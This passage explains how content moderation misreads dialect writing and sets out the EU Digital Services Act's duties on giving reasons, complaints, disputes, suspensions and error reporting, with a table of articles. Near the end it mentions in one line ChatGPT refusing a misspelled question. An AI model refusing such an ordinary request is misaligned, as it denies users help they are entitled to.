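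Platforms have options short of removal. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest nudging people to reconsider a message or "quarantining" it, for example behind a warning that lets the recipient choose whether to read it. Tonneau and colleagues suggest showing hateful posts to fewer people. But if the platform reduces a post's reach secretly, a writer whose dialect it misread can't correct the mistake and may conclude that nobody was interested in the post.

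### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people some protection against these mistakes. The official text from the Council of the EU includes these duties:

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Enforce rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression | All intermediary services, including online platforms |
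| 17 | Give clear and specific reasons for removing or demoting content, or for suspending an account | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and don't decide them solely by automated means | Online platforms, except micro and small companies |
| 21 | Let users take disputes to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding | Online platforms, except micro and small companies |
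| 23 | Suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time | Online platforms, except micro and small companies |

The reasons under Article 17 must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule involved, and any use of automated tools, so a notice that a message "looked suspicious" would probably not be enough. The duty to give reasons covers demotion, so a platform generally can't reduce a post's reach in secret. The duty doesn't apply if the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in bulk.

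Article 20 requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to know the writer's dialect, but someone who can't read romanized Bangla is hardly qualified to decide whether a message in it is a threat.

Before suspending someone under Article 23, a platform must consider how many manifestly illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious the items were and, where it can be identified, what the person intended. A filter's count of blocked messages wouldn't satisfy this test, because some of the blocks may be mistakes. The article covers only illegal content, so a user suspended for disguising a swear word that only the platform's own rules forbid has to rely on more general protections, such as proportionate enforcement and the right to complain.

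The Act also requires all but the smallest companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. That could reveal a filter that works badly in Maltese, but not one that works badly in Arabizi or romanized Hindi, because Arabic and Hindi aren't official EU languages. The Act doesn't require separate figures for dialects of English either.

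These duties apply only partly to chatbots. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission designated Roblox and Reddit as very large online platforms, but ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The rules on complaints and suspensions apply to online platforms, so the search engine designation alone doesn't give someone a right to appeal when ChatGPT refuses a misspelled question.

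Legal rights also help only if people can use them. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool. Meta has four months to reduce this to two.
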